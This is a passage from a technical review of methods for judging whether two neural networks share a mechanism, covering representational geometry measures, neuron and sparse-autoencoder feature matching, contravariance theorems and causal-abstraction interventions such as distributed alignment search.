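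Whether two networks count as similar can therefore depend on the measure, and *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) finds that the measures often conflict. The scores also depend on how many inputs and neurons are used to compute them.

### The same function with different geometry, and the reverse

A better measure would not solve the whole problem, because a network's function and the geometry of its hidden layer can vary independently. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) show this in *Not all solutions are created equal* using a two-layer linear network, which turns an input x into hidden activations h = W₁x and then into an output W₂h. The network's function is the product W₂W₁.

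We can change the geometry without changing the function by replacing W₁ with GW₁ and W₂ with W₂G⁻¹, where G is any invertible matrix. The product W₂W₁ stays the same because G⁻¹G cancels. But the hidden activations are now Gh, and unless G is a rotation or reflection, the dot products between them generally change. CCA is invariant to this change. However, a hidden layer can carry information that the task doesn't need, as long as W₂ gives it zero weight or cancels it out, and two networks that carry different extra information can score low even on CCA.

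Replacing W₂ while keeping W₁ fixed changes the function a network computes but not its hidden activations, so every measure of geometric similarity gives the original and modified networks a perfect score.

Braun and colleagues describe every pair of weight matrices that fits the training data as well as possible, and pick out three classes of these pairs. Here H stands for the hidden activations on the training inputs.

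| Class of solution | What it minimises, among the best-fitting weights | Geometry of the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| General | nothing further | almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | ‖W₂W₁‖² | almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation norm | ‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖² | unique, up to rotation and reflection |
| Minimum weight norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | unique, up to rotation and reflection |

"Almost arbitrary" is meant literally. One of their tasks places 16 items in a hierarchy, in which a pea, for example, is both a vegetable and a plant. They found general solutions whose hidden activations for the 16 items form the shape of an elephant. In the minimum-representation-norm solutions, items that are close in the hierarchy have similar activations.

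They also let the weights drift randomly within a class. RSA scores fluctuated whenever one of the two networks came from a flexible class, even if both computed the same function. Scores were steady between networks from the last two classes. But these two classes generally have different geometries, so a network from one can score below 1 against a network from the other even when both compute the same function. A high or low RSA score can therefore reflect the kind of solution that training happened to reach.

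### Why noise in the weights restores the link

Trained networks often have hidden layers that mirror the structure of the task, and Braun and colleagues ask what could favour such layers. They prove that networks with the lowest possible error on a second dataset can still have almost arbitrary geometry, so performance on new data does not favour them. Robustness to noisy inputs does not favour them either. Noise ξ in the input changes the output by W₂W₁ξ, and W₂W₁ is the function the network computes, so two networks with the same function are equally sensitive to noise whatever their hidden layers look like.

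Noise in the weights affects each layer separately. An error in W₂ multiplies the hidden activations, so large activations make it worse. W₂ in turn multiplies any error that noise in W₁ has caused, so large output weights make that worse. If the noise in the two layers is suitably scaled, the expected loss grows with

‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖².

This is exactly the quantity that minimum-representation-norm solutions minimise, and their geometry is unique up to rotation and reflection.

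A network with one hidden neuron that should return 1 when its input is 1 needs w₁w₂ = 1. With w₁ = w₂ = 1, the squared weights sum to 2. With w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1, they sum to 100.01, so the same amount of noise in the weights causes about fifty times as much squared error in the output. Noise in the input passes through both networks unchanged.

In these linear networks, a shared task leads to matching geometry only if something also pushes both networks towards robust weights. Ordinary training may do this because it tends to favour small weights, but Braun and colleagues warn against assuming it without evidence.

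### Nonlinear networks

Nobody has a complete description of the solutions for nonlinear networks, so Braun and colleagues used simulations. They trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons to read handwritten digits. They then altered its weights until its activations for 1,024 training images together formed a picture of two elephants, without changing its predicted label for any training image.

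They also made four changes that preserve the exact outputs on the training data:

- rescaling a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights by factors that cancel
- adding neurons with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero
- duplicating neurons and halving the outgoing weights of both copies
- changing the incoming weights along input directions that the training images never use.

As in the linear case, none of these changes noticeably raised the error on new images when there was no noise. The last change made the network more sensitive to noise in its inputs. The other three made it more sensitive to noise in its weights, though duplication did less harm because the noise in the two copies partly averages out.

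The added neurons with zero outgoing weights are the most relevant to the question of mechanism. They have no effect on the output, so they aren't part of the mechanism that produces it, but they can change the distances between the activations for different inputs as much as the experimenter chooses.

### Does similar geometry guarantee similar function after all?

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove what looks like the opposite result: full representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. They call two representations R₁ and R₂ representationally similar if they contain the same information about the input x:

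I(x; R₂ | R₁) = I(x; R₁ | R₂) = 0.

I(x; R₂ | R₁) is the information that R₂ adds about x once R₁ is known. R₁ and R₂ are functionally similar for a task if the same holds with the correct answer in place of x.

The guarantee covers every task whose answer the input determines. If R₂ adds nothing about the input once we know R₁, it can't add anything about that answer, and the same is true with R₁ and R₂ swapped. The converse fails, because two representations can both identify the animal in a photograph while only one of them also records the background.

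Information can be present but too scrambled for a later layer to extract. Almudévar and Ortega therefore give a second version that counts only usable information, which is what a chosen family of maps can extract. To score two representations, they measure the share of variance in each that the best map in the family can reconstruct from the other, and take the lower share. The guarantee still holds if composing any two maps in the family gives another map in the family, as with linear maps.

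They checked this on 58 image-recognition networks and 12,459 pairs of layers, by translating one network's activations and feeding them into the other's later layers. As the reconstruction score approached 1, so did the probability that the combined network kept more than 95% of the original accuracy. Many combined networks with low reconstruction scores also kept their accuracy. In networks without convolutions, CKA and RSA closely tracked the reconstruction score for rotation and uniform scaling (R² = 0.937 and 0.912). The experiments didn't include transformers or compare different types of architecture.

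The two results are compatible because they rest on different definitions of "function" and "representation". Braun and colleagues define a network's function as the output it produces with its own W₂, and they compare representations by their dot products. For Almudévar and Ortega, functional similarity depends on what a suitable new output layer or connector could extract, and they compare the information in the representations. The table applies both sets of definitions to three pairs of linear networks, allowing any linear map as a connector.

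| Pair of networks | Same outputs? | Same dot products? | Functionally similar, by usable information? | Representationally similar, by usable information? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same hidden activations, different W₂ | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Hidden activations stretched by G, with W₂ compensating | yes | no | yes | yes |
| One hidden layer also holds details that the task doesn't need | yes | no | yes | no |

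In the first row, Braun and colleagues would describe the networks as having the same representation but computing different functions, while Almudévar and Ortega would describe them as able to perform the same tasks. Both descriptions are correct. But judging whether two networks share a mechanism requires knowing what their later layers do, so a guarantee about what those layers could do is not enough.

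### Is matching geometry sufficient?

Matching geometry is not sufficient for a shared mechanism, even if the match is perfect at every layer. The two networks in the earlier example both hold a, c, s and t in their hidden layers, and their outputs are identical too. All four measures therefore give a perfect score at both layers, although one network runs P and the other runs Q. The networks differ in the weights between the layers, which none of the measures takes into account. Only an intervention, such as changing s while holding t fixed, would reveal this difference in the activations.

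*The Geometry of Updates* (Sweeney, 2026) proves a related result about learning. Suppose two tasks use the same network and produce identical activations, but have no labels in common. The update to each output weight is proportional to an activation times an output error. Since the errors for the two tasks fall on different outputs, the updates are orthogonal. But any measure that uses only activations will give this pair the same score as a task compared with itself.

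Sweeney also tested this on a language model by keeping the prompt fixed and changing only the word the model had to answer with. Activations alone identified the best source of training data 20% of the time, no better than guessing, while a measure that also used the output errors identified it 66.7% of the time. The experiment is about how networks change in training, not how a trained network computes, but in both cases identical activations don't determine how the next layer uses them. A recurrent network and a transformer can score as similar even though neither can use the other's activations.

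### Is it necessary?

If "mechanism" means the algorithm, matching geometry isn't necessary either. The earlier pair of networks both run P, but one encodes s as a single number and the other uses a separate neuron for each possible value. In the first, the distance between two inputs grows with the difference between their sums, while in the second, any two different sums are equally far apart. If s takes K equally common values, linear CKA between the two encodings is 1/√(K − 1), which is about 0.33 for 10 values and 0.1 for 101. Since this approaches zero as K grows, networks that share an algorithm can score below any fixed CKA threshold above zero.

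The encodings can even be of the same kind. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes four neurons that represent a direction on a circle. Each neuron's activation is the cosine of the angle between the input and its preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative. In one version, the preferred directions are 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. In another, each is rotated by 45°. A linear readout can recover the direction exactly from either version.

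The two versions produce different geometry on inputs at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. In the first, each input activates one neuron, so the activation vectors for any two of these inputs have a dot product of 0. In the second, each input activates two neurons and shares one with each neighbouring input, so the vectors for neighbouring inputs have a dot product of 0.5. Linear CKA between the versions is about 0.82, although they differ only in the neurons' positions on the circle.

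Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth point out that the versions are equivalent only for tasks that treat all directions alike. For example, a linear readout can separate the inputs at 0° and 180° from those at 90° and 270° in the first version but not in the second, where each neuron's total activation is the same for both pairs.

A stricter definition of "mechanism" can make matching geometry necessary. For example, we could say that two networks share a mechanism only if their hidden layers agree up to rotation and reflection. A Procrustes distance above zero would then mean that their mechanisms differ under that definition, but the networks could still run the same algorithm.

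## Do individual neurons or features have to match?

Most measures of geometry ignore rotations, but rotating a network's activations can change what the network computes. A function such as ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so its effect depends on which directions the neurons represent. Unit matching is a stricter standard that accounts for this by counting two networks as alike only if the neurons of one have counterparts in the other.

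### Pairing up neurons

Unit matching goes back to Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, who compared image-recognition networks trained from different seeds. They ran the networks on the same images and recorded every neuron's activations. For each neuron i in one network and each neuron j in the same layer of another, they computed the correlation

C_ij = E[(x_i − μ_i)(y_j − μ_j)] / (σ_i σ_j),

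where x_i and y_j are the two neurons' activations, μ is a neuron's mean and σ its standard deviation. A neuron that always fires twice as strongly as another still correlates perfectly with it.

The remaining step is to choose the pairs. Suppose networks A and B have three neurons each, with these correlations:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
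| A3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

A greedy method pairs the two neurons with the highest correlation, removes them, and repeats. It pairs A1 with B1 (0.9) and A3 with B3 (0.7), which leaves A2 with B2 (0.2), for a total of 1.8. The best one-to-one assignment pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, for a total of 0.8 + 0.85 + 0.7 = 2.35. The Hungarian algorithm finds this best assignment without trying every combination.

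We could also pair each neuron in A with its best match in B, even if that match is already paired with another neuron. The total rises to 2.45, but A1 and A2 now share B1, and B2 has no partner. The total also depends on the direction of matching, since pairing each neuron in B with its best match in A gives 2.4. For layers of unequal width, *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) uses soft matching, which can split a neuron's match among several neurons in the other layer.

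The networks in the 2015 study were almost equally accurate, at between 58.65% and 58.84%, yet many neurons in one network had no counterpart in another with a correlation above 0.5. These unmatched neurons made up 17% of the first layer, 37% of the second, 63% of the third, 92% of the fourth and 75% of the fifth. Some of the matches a search finds will be coincidences. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) still found roughly 20 to 100 matches between language models after scrambling the order of one model's activations.

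### Neurons that match only as a group

A neuron can lack a close match in another network even if that network holds the same information. Suppose two neurons in one network hold x and y, which are independent and have equal variance, and two neurons in another hold (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2. Each neuron's correlation with either neuron in the other pair is only about 0.71 in absolute value. But a 45-degree rotation, with one sign flipped, turns one pair into the other exactly.

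To look for matches of this kind, Li, Yosinski and colleagues predicted each neuron in one network from a weighted sum of neurons in another, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. Each prediction needed an average of 4.7 neurons in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. They concluded that small groups of neurons cover the same subspace in both networks but divide it up differently. In the three later layers, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, for reasons they did not understand.

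If networks could divide up their activation spaces in any way, a randomly rotated network would match another as well as the original does. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested this on 12 language models. They studied the residual stream, the running total that each part of a transformer reads from and adds to. They used some of 627 sentences to find the most correlated unit in another model for each unit in one model, then measured the correlation on the remaining sentences.

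The average unit-matching score was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The original axes did better in all 12 pairs of models, so they aren't completely arbitrary. However, the best rotation that de Varda and colleagues could find did far better than either. Because a random rotation can score almost as high as the original axes, a unit-matching score means little without that comparison.

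### Matching learned features

Since a feature may be spread over many neurons, researchers often match features instead. They usually find them with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_F d_F.

The directions d_k and the constant b are the same for every input. The strengths z_k vary with the input, and most are zero. Each direction, together with its strengths, is one learned feature. To compare two networks, a researcher can train an autoencoder on each and correlate the features' strengths on shared inputs, just as with neurons.

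But an autoencoder's features also depend on its random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders with different seeds on the same activations. They could compare feature directions directly because both dictionaries describe the same space. They counted a feature as shared if its dictionary direction and the direction that triggers it each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same feature in the other autoencoder. By this rule, autoencoders trained on a small Pythia model shared 42% of their features, and those trained on the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

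Training more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of one autoencoder's features still appeared in none of the others. Larger dictionaries reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it. All of this disagreement comes from the autoencoders, because they were trained on the same network. Anyone who finds that two networks share few features therefore needs to know how many features two autoencoders trained on one of those networks would share under the same matching rule.

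*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) explains part of the disagreement. The researchers trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that features reappeared about 75% of the time on average, under a looser rule that compared only the dictionary directions. Most features reappeared either in nearly every autoencoder or, less often, in almost none.

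The unstable features tended to be rare and to respond to things like punctuation and fragments of words. Removing them harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable features, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features. Yet the unstable features together spanned largely the same subspace from seed to seed. This is like the example of x and y, except that the autoencoders determine the axes. A feature that has no match in the other dictionary may still be present there as a mixture of several features.

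### Do matching features do the same thing?

Two features can also point in the same direction but respond to different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matched features have the same effect. Li trained several autoencoders with different seeds on the same layer of an image model, removed one feature's contribution, and recorded how the model's output changed, then did the same with the matching feature from another autoencoder. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

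| Model and layer | Features per autoencoder | Matched pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% |

No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches among the features, so the matches carry information. But in layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with closely aligned directions failed.

A formula for the mismatch at the layer itself shows how this can happen:

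error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ.

Here c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ is the cosine between the features' strengths across all parts of the images, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Comparing directions alone checks only c. Even if the directions are identical and the features equally strong (c = r = 1), the error is 2 − 2ρ, so ρ must be above 0.875 to keep the error below a quarter.

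The formula predicted the outcome for all but about 1% of pairs. One exception persisted on new images. Its error was 0.18 at the layer but 0.45 at the output, so the later layers had magnified a small difference. Those later layers were the same for both features, whereas in two separate networks they would differ as well.

### One dictionary for two networks

A crosscoder avoids having to match two dictionaries by training a single one on both networks. Each feature k has one direction in network A, d_k^A, and another in network B, d_k^B. The crosscoder combines both networks' activations into one list of feature strengths and uses it to reconstruct each network. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, classify the features by relative length:

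R_k = ‖d_k^A‖ / (‖d_k^A‖ + ‖d_k^B‖).

A value near 0.5 means the feature is shared, and a value near 1 means it belongs to A. For example, lengths of 3 and 1 give 0.75.

Training an ordinary crosscoder favours shared features, because they help to reconstruct both networks. Jiralerspong and Bricken counter this by reserving part of the dictionary for each network. In a simulation where they knew which concepts were exclusive to one network, their version found more of those concepts but generally produced more false positives. When they used it to compare Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, it found a Qwen feature that promotes the Chinese Communist Party's positions and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism.

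A crosscoder can also make a shared feature look exclusive. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study language change, warns that this can happen when a penalty meant to keep features sparse shrinks a shared feature unevenly. As a control, it trains a second crosscoder to see how many features look exclusive when there is no systematic difference.

Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, built one dictionary of features for four language models from different families. It retained 96.6% of the variance that separate autoencoders explained. Feature strengths correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as when separate autoencoders were matched afterwards. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that some of this agreement may arise because the training objective rewards reconstructing each model from the other models' features. The results therefore show that one set of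 features can describe all four models well, but not that the models would have arrived at that set independently.

### When a hard task forces neurons to match

So far, the evidence suggests that many neurons in one network have no counterpart in the other. But Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove that neurons must have one under certain conditions. The title refers to the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so networks that solve them should be more alike.

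The theorems compare the weighted sums that neurons compute before applying ReLU or a similar function. They use two definitions:

- Two layers are weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant turns one network's values into the other's on every input of the task, without losing information.
- They are strongly aligned if each neuron's value is a fixed nonzero multiple of its counterpart's.

The pairs x, y and (x + y)/√2, (x − y)/√2 are weakly but not strongly aligned. Applying ReLU creates creases along x = 0 and y = 0 for the first pair, and along the diagonals x = −y and x = y for the second. The next layer takes weighted sums of the results, and no linear map can move a crease. So if the task's inputs fall on both sides of these lines and the next layers use all the neurons, those layers can't be weakly aligned. Under these conditions, if two networks are weakly aligned at two consecutive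 layers, their creases must coincide, and the neurons in the earlier layer must match.

This argument applies only to neurons that the task uses. A ReLU neuron is used if its weighted sum is positive on some inputs and negative on others, the next layer gives it a nonzero weight, and its crease doesn't coincide with another neuron's. Let d be the number of neurons in the first network's layer. Let m be the smallest number of used neurons in that layer with which any network of this architecture can reach the required loss. Then

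share of neurons that match ≥ m/d.

If a layer has 1,000 neurons and the task can't be solved with fewer than 600, the theorem guarantees that at least 60% of the layer's neurons have an exact counterpart. If the minimum is 50, the guarantee falls to 5%. A task is "hard" in this sense if the minimum number of neurons it needs (m) is close to the number in the layer (d).

A network can add positive numbers without any hidden neuron crossing zero, so m is 0 and the theorem allows P and Q to have completely different neurons.

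### Zippering

Weak alignment at two consecutive layers is a lot to assume. A second theorem assumes it only at the last layer, but also requires every layer to be minimal, which roughly means that no neuron's contribution can be merged with or replaced by those of others. Under these conditions, the layer before the last must be strongly aligned. The same argument then applies to each earlier layer in turn, which Yamins and Nayebi call zippering. The exceptions make up a vanishingly small part of the space of possible weights.

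Real networks are never exactly aligned, so there is also an approximate version. If e is the error at the last layer, the share of neurons in layer r that match with an accuracy of at least θ is at least

1 − e²·L² / ((1 − θ)²·d_r),

where d_r is the number of neurons in layer r, and L is the product of one factor for each layer in between. Each factor limits how much the error can grow in one step back.

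The bound depends heavily on these factors. Suppose each one is 2, the layer is five steps from the end and has 1,000 neurons, e is 0.1 and θ is 0.9. Then L² is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the bound is 1 − 1.024 = −0.024, which guarantees nothing. If the layer is instead one step from the end, L² is 4 and the bound is 99.6%. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated the factors for any real architecture, so nobody knows which case is more realistic.

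### Do large models meet the conditions?

Yamins and Nayebi argue that a large model can be minimal even if it has far more parameters than it seems to need, because m counts the neurons a task needs in one layer, not the parameters of the whole model. A model can have many interchangeable settings of its weights and still use most of its neurons. They also point out that larger language models keep getting better at prediction, which suggests that the additional capacity is useful.

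This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't establish that m/d is high. Since m is a minimum over all possible solutions, a single narrower solution lowers it. If a layer has 4,096 neurons and some network could reach the same loss with 1,024 of them, the guarantee falls to 25%, even if the trained network uses all 4,096. Duplicate neurons violate minimality without reducing accuracy. Yamins and Nayebi agree that m/d has to be measured, for example by removing neurons or retraining narrower networks. They also leave open whether training tends to produce the rare exceptions.

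The existing experiments don't settle the question. In the 2015 study, 92% of fourth-layer neurons had no good match, but this isn't a clear counterexample because the study compared activations after ReLU, where even general linear predictions were poor. More recent work that Yamins and Nayebi cite found that image networks from different seeds are close to weakly aligned before each ReLU and become less aligned after it.

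The small effect that de Varda and colleagues found in language models doesn't test the theory either. In a transformer, the theorems apply to the neurons and attention heads inside each block, but not to the axes of the residual stream, because no function acts on those axes one at a time. De Varda and colleagues suggest that the slight preference comes from training, perhaps from an optimiser that scales each weight's updates separately.

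### One algorithm without matching neurons

If "mechanism" means the algorithm, neurons don't have to match. For example, the two networks for P described earlier encode s differently. If s takes ten equally spaced and equally common values, no neuron that stands for a single value has a correlation above about 0.52 with the neuron that stores s as a number. The contravariance theorems don't rule out such a mismatch, because no linear map can turn one number into ten separate indicators, so the two encodings aren't weakly aligned.

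A mismatch between individual neurons or features is weak evidence that two networks work differently, because the networks may use different axes or encodings. If the comparison used learned features, the autoencoders may also have divided the same subspace differently.

### Matching neurons with different wiring

Matching neurons aren't sufficient either. The two networks with a layer of a, c, s and t have perfectly matching neurons in that layer, but one then computes s + c and the other computes a + t.

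This is possible only because the layer is redundant. Suppose two networks have the same activations h in one layer and compute the same weighted sums from them in the next, so that Wh = W′h, or (W − W′)h = 0, for every input. If no neuron's activation is a weighted sum of the others' (plus a constant), W and W′ must be equal. In the example, s + c always equals a + t, so the weights can differ without changing the result.

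Without such redundancy, an exact match at two consecutive layers also fixes the weights between them. But a layer always looks redundant if the researcher tests it on fewer inputs than it has neurons. If a layer is nearly redundant, two networks can have almost the same activations but very different weights.

A close one-to-one match between neurons on new inputs establishes that both networks compute the same quantities at that layer, up to scale. Researchers can also use the match to identify which weights to compare. If the weights also agree after the neurons are reordered and rescaled, the two networks carry out the same steps and share a mechanism even in the strictest sense. If the weights differ, researchers have to intervene on the matched neurons to find out whether the later layers use them in the same way.

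## Do both networks carry out the same causal algorithm?

To find out whether two networks use their internal values in the same way, researchers have to change those values and observe the effects. They usually compare the networks indirectly, by writing down a candidate algorithm, looking for its variables in each network separately, and concluding that the networks run the same algorithm if it fits both. *Model Alignment Search* instead swaps activations between the two networks, and Sun and Toneva's method needs no candidate algorithm.

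### Swapping an intermediate value

An interchange intervention uses two inputs, called the base and the source. The researcher runs the network on the source and records some of its activations. The researcher then runs the network on the base, replaces the corresponding activations with the recorded ones, and reads the output.

Suppose the candidate algorithm adds the first two numbers and then adds the third. Let the base input be (1, 2, 3) and the source input be (4, 5, 7). On the source, the algorithm's intermediate value is 4 + 5 = 9. Inserting this value while the algorithm processes the base gives 9 + 3 = 12, so a network that runs this algorithm should also return 12 after the corresponding intervention.

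P's middle layer holds c and the sum s = a + b. Replacing s with 9 gives 9 + 3 = 12, as predicted. Q's middle layer holds a and the sum t = b + c. On the source, t is 12, so the swap gives 1 + 12 = 13 rather than 12. The candidate algorithm that adds the last two numbers first fits Q but not P.

| Candidate algorithm | Predicted output | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a and b first | 12 | 12 | 13 |
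| Adds b and c first | 13 | 12 | 13 |

A single swap can fail to distinguish the two networks. With (4, 5, 6) as the source, for example, both return 12. Q matches the prediction of P's algorithm whenever a and c change by the same amount from base to source. If all the numbers are drawn at random from 1 to 10, this happens for 6.7% of base-source pairs.

Swapping some other part of Q's middle layer would not help either. The sources (4, 5, 7) and (4, 7, 5) produce the same values of a and t, but P's algorithm predicts different outputs for them, 12 and 14, so no swap at this layer can produce both.

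### Causal abstraction

These tests rest on the theory of causal abstraction, which treats both the network and the algorithm as sets of variables linked by cause and effect. An alignment map τ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm A is a causal abstraction of the network N if, for every input x and every intervention i that has a counterpart in the algorithm,

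τ(N with intervention i, on input x) = A with intervention τ(i), on input τ(x).

In other words, intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same outcome as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) shows that any such simplification combines three operations: ignoring variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. For example, merging the neurons that each stand for one value of s recovers s. Two networks that encode s differently can therefore both fit P's algorithm, even if they fail tests for matching geometry or neurons.

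Real networks rarely satisfy the equation exactly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. Measured against P's algorithm, P scores 100% and Q scores 6.7%.

### Finding a variable that is spread over many neurons

We know which neuron in P holds s. In a trained network, a variable may be spread over many neurons, and swapping neurons one at a time can miss it. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network that has two hidden neurons and computes "x₁ and x₂". Its inputs are 0 for false and 1 for true, and its hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

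h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂.

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. Suppose the base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1). Changing x₁ from 0 to 1 should turn the answer from false to true. But if we copy h₁ from the source run into the base run, the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the answer stays false.

If we first rotate the activations back by 20 degrees, the two coordinates become x₁ and x₂. Copying the first coordinate from the source then gives (1, 1). Rotating this forward again gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28, which add up to 1.88, so the network now outputs "true".

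Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues propose, learns such a rotation:

1. The researcher chooses a layer, a variable of the algorithm, and the number of coordinates, k, that may hold it.
2. DAS starts with an arbitrary rotation R and applies it to the layer's activations on a base and on a source.
3. It replaces the first k rotated coordinates of the base with those of the source, undoes the rotation, and runs the rest of the network.
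4. It compares the output with the algorithm's prediction and adjusts R to reduce the error, leaving the network's own weights unchanged.
5. After repeating this for many pairs, the researcher measures IIA, ideally on pairs that DAS has not seen.

Steps 2 and 3 amount to the formula

h_new = R⁻¹[(1 − D)·R·h_base + D·R·h_source],

where D keeps the first k coordinates and sets the rest to zero.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a network that receives four objects, w, x, y and z, and decides whether the statements "w = x" and "y = z" are both true or both false. The candidate algorithm computes each equality and then compares the two answers. With the best rotation, IIA reached 100% in the network's first layer, while a search over groups of neurons reached only 60%. An algorithm that stores the first object and does all the computation in the last step also solves the task, but its IIA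 stayed near 50%, the level of chance, so producing the right outputs was not enough for an algorithm to score well under DAS.

### A variable or its ingredients?

Even a perfect IIA doesn't always show that a network has computed a variable. Q's input layer holds a, b and c separately. If we replace both a and b in that layer with their values from another input, Q returns 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, as P's algorithm predicts, although Q never computes a + b.

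Geiger and colleagues found this in BERT, fine-tuned to predict whether one sentence implies another. The sentences differed in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". A set of rotated coordinates seemed to hold the relation between the two words, with an IIA of 100%. But a second rotation split these coordinates into separate representations of the words, with an IIA of up to 98%. BERT may therefore have stored the two words and computed their relation later. The same check on the equality network gave an IIA of about 50%, so that network appears to store the equality itself.

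### Comparing networks through a list of candidates

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, used candidate algorithms to compare different types of network. Each network saw between 1 and 20 symbols followed by a trigger, and then had to produce the same number of response symbols and stop. Grant and colleagues trained five seeds of each type, almost all to above 99% accuracy, and tested three algorithms:

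- Up-Down keeps one count, which rises with each symbol seen and falls with each response. It stops at 0.
- Up-Up keeps separate counts of symbols and responses, and stops when they are equal.
- The third algorithm keeps no running count. At each step, it looks back over the whole sequence, adds 1 for every symbol and −1 for every response, and stops when the total is 0.

Interventions can distinguish these algorithms. If a network runs Up-Down, replacing a count of 3 with a count of 5 should make it produce two more responses. Recurrent networks, which pass a single internal state from one step to the next, fitted Up-Down, while small transformers without position encodings fitted the third algorithm. Grant and colleagues also prove that transformers with too few layers can't rely on a running count, so a network's design can limit which algorithms it is able to run.

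Seemingly minor changes to the task also greatly affected how well rotations could isolate the count. Grant and colleagues therefore extended DAS from rotations to other invertible linear maps.

### The candidate needs a stated level of detail

An algorithm with no intermediate variables turns a, b and c directly into their sum. It fits P, Q and every other network that adds correctly, because it has no intermediate values to swap. The algorithm still fits both networks if we add a variable that holds the final total. If we replace the whole middle layer of either network with its activations on (4, 5, 7), the output is 16, as the algorithm predicts.

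Pîslar and colleagues call this the trivial model. When they tested it on their version of GPT-2 small, which adds three numbers, its IIA was perfect at every layer. The trivial model would score equally well on any other network that solves the task.

Sun and Toneva point out that every circuit is an interpretation of itself. A list of all of a network's neurons and weights fits that network perfectly, but it would not fit another network that runs the same algorithm with a different encoding. A researcher who claims that two networks run the same algorithm therefore has to state which intermediate variables both must have.

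### Objection: too many algorithms fit

Méloux and colleagues studied small networks and found that many explanations can pass. One of the networks has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be computed as "x or y, but not both", as "x and not y, or y and not x", and in many other ways.

Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations of this network in two ways. Starting from the network, they found 85 circuits that reproduced its outputs perfectly. These circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each as a sequence of logical steps, or 45,543 in total. Starting from just two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to map them onto the neurons with perfect IIA, including at least one for each algorithm.

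Many of these mappings place the same algorithm in different neurons, which doesn't matter if we only want to know which algorithm the network runs. But different algorithms also fit the same network, which is a problem because sharing an algorithm is then not transitive. Suppose network 1 fits algorithms A and B, network 2 fits B and C, and network 3 fits C and D. Networks 1 and 2 share an algorithm, as do 2 and 3, but 1 and 3 do not. Fixing one algorithm in advance avoids this, but the verdict then depends on which algorithm the researcher picked.

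Rival explanations can fit XOR easily because it has only four inputs, and so only 16 combinations of base and source inputs, ignoring the noise that Méloux and colleagues added. Adding three numbers from 1 to 10 gives a million such combinations. Networks that had to compute several logical functions at once also admitted fewer explanations, at least up to four functions.

However, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* also found more equivalent circuits in wider networks and only a weak link between sparsity and having a unique circuit.

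An algorithm's good fit to two networks is not enough to show that they share a mechanism if a rival algorithm fits just as well. Méloux and colleagues note that multiple explanations may be acceptable to someone who only wants to predict or control a network.

### Objection: a flexible map can fit almost anything

DAS uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any translation between activations and variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a restriction on the alignment map, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

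- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all texts can.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- At every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

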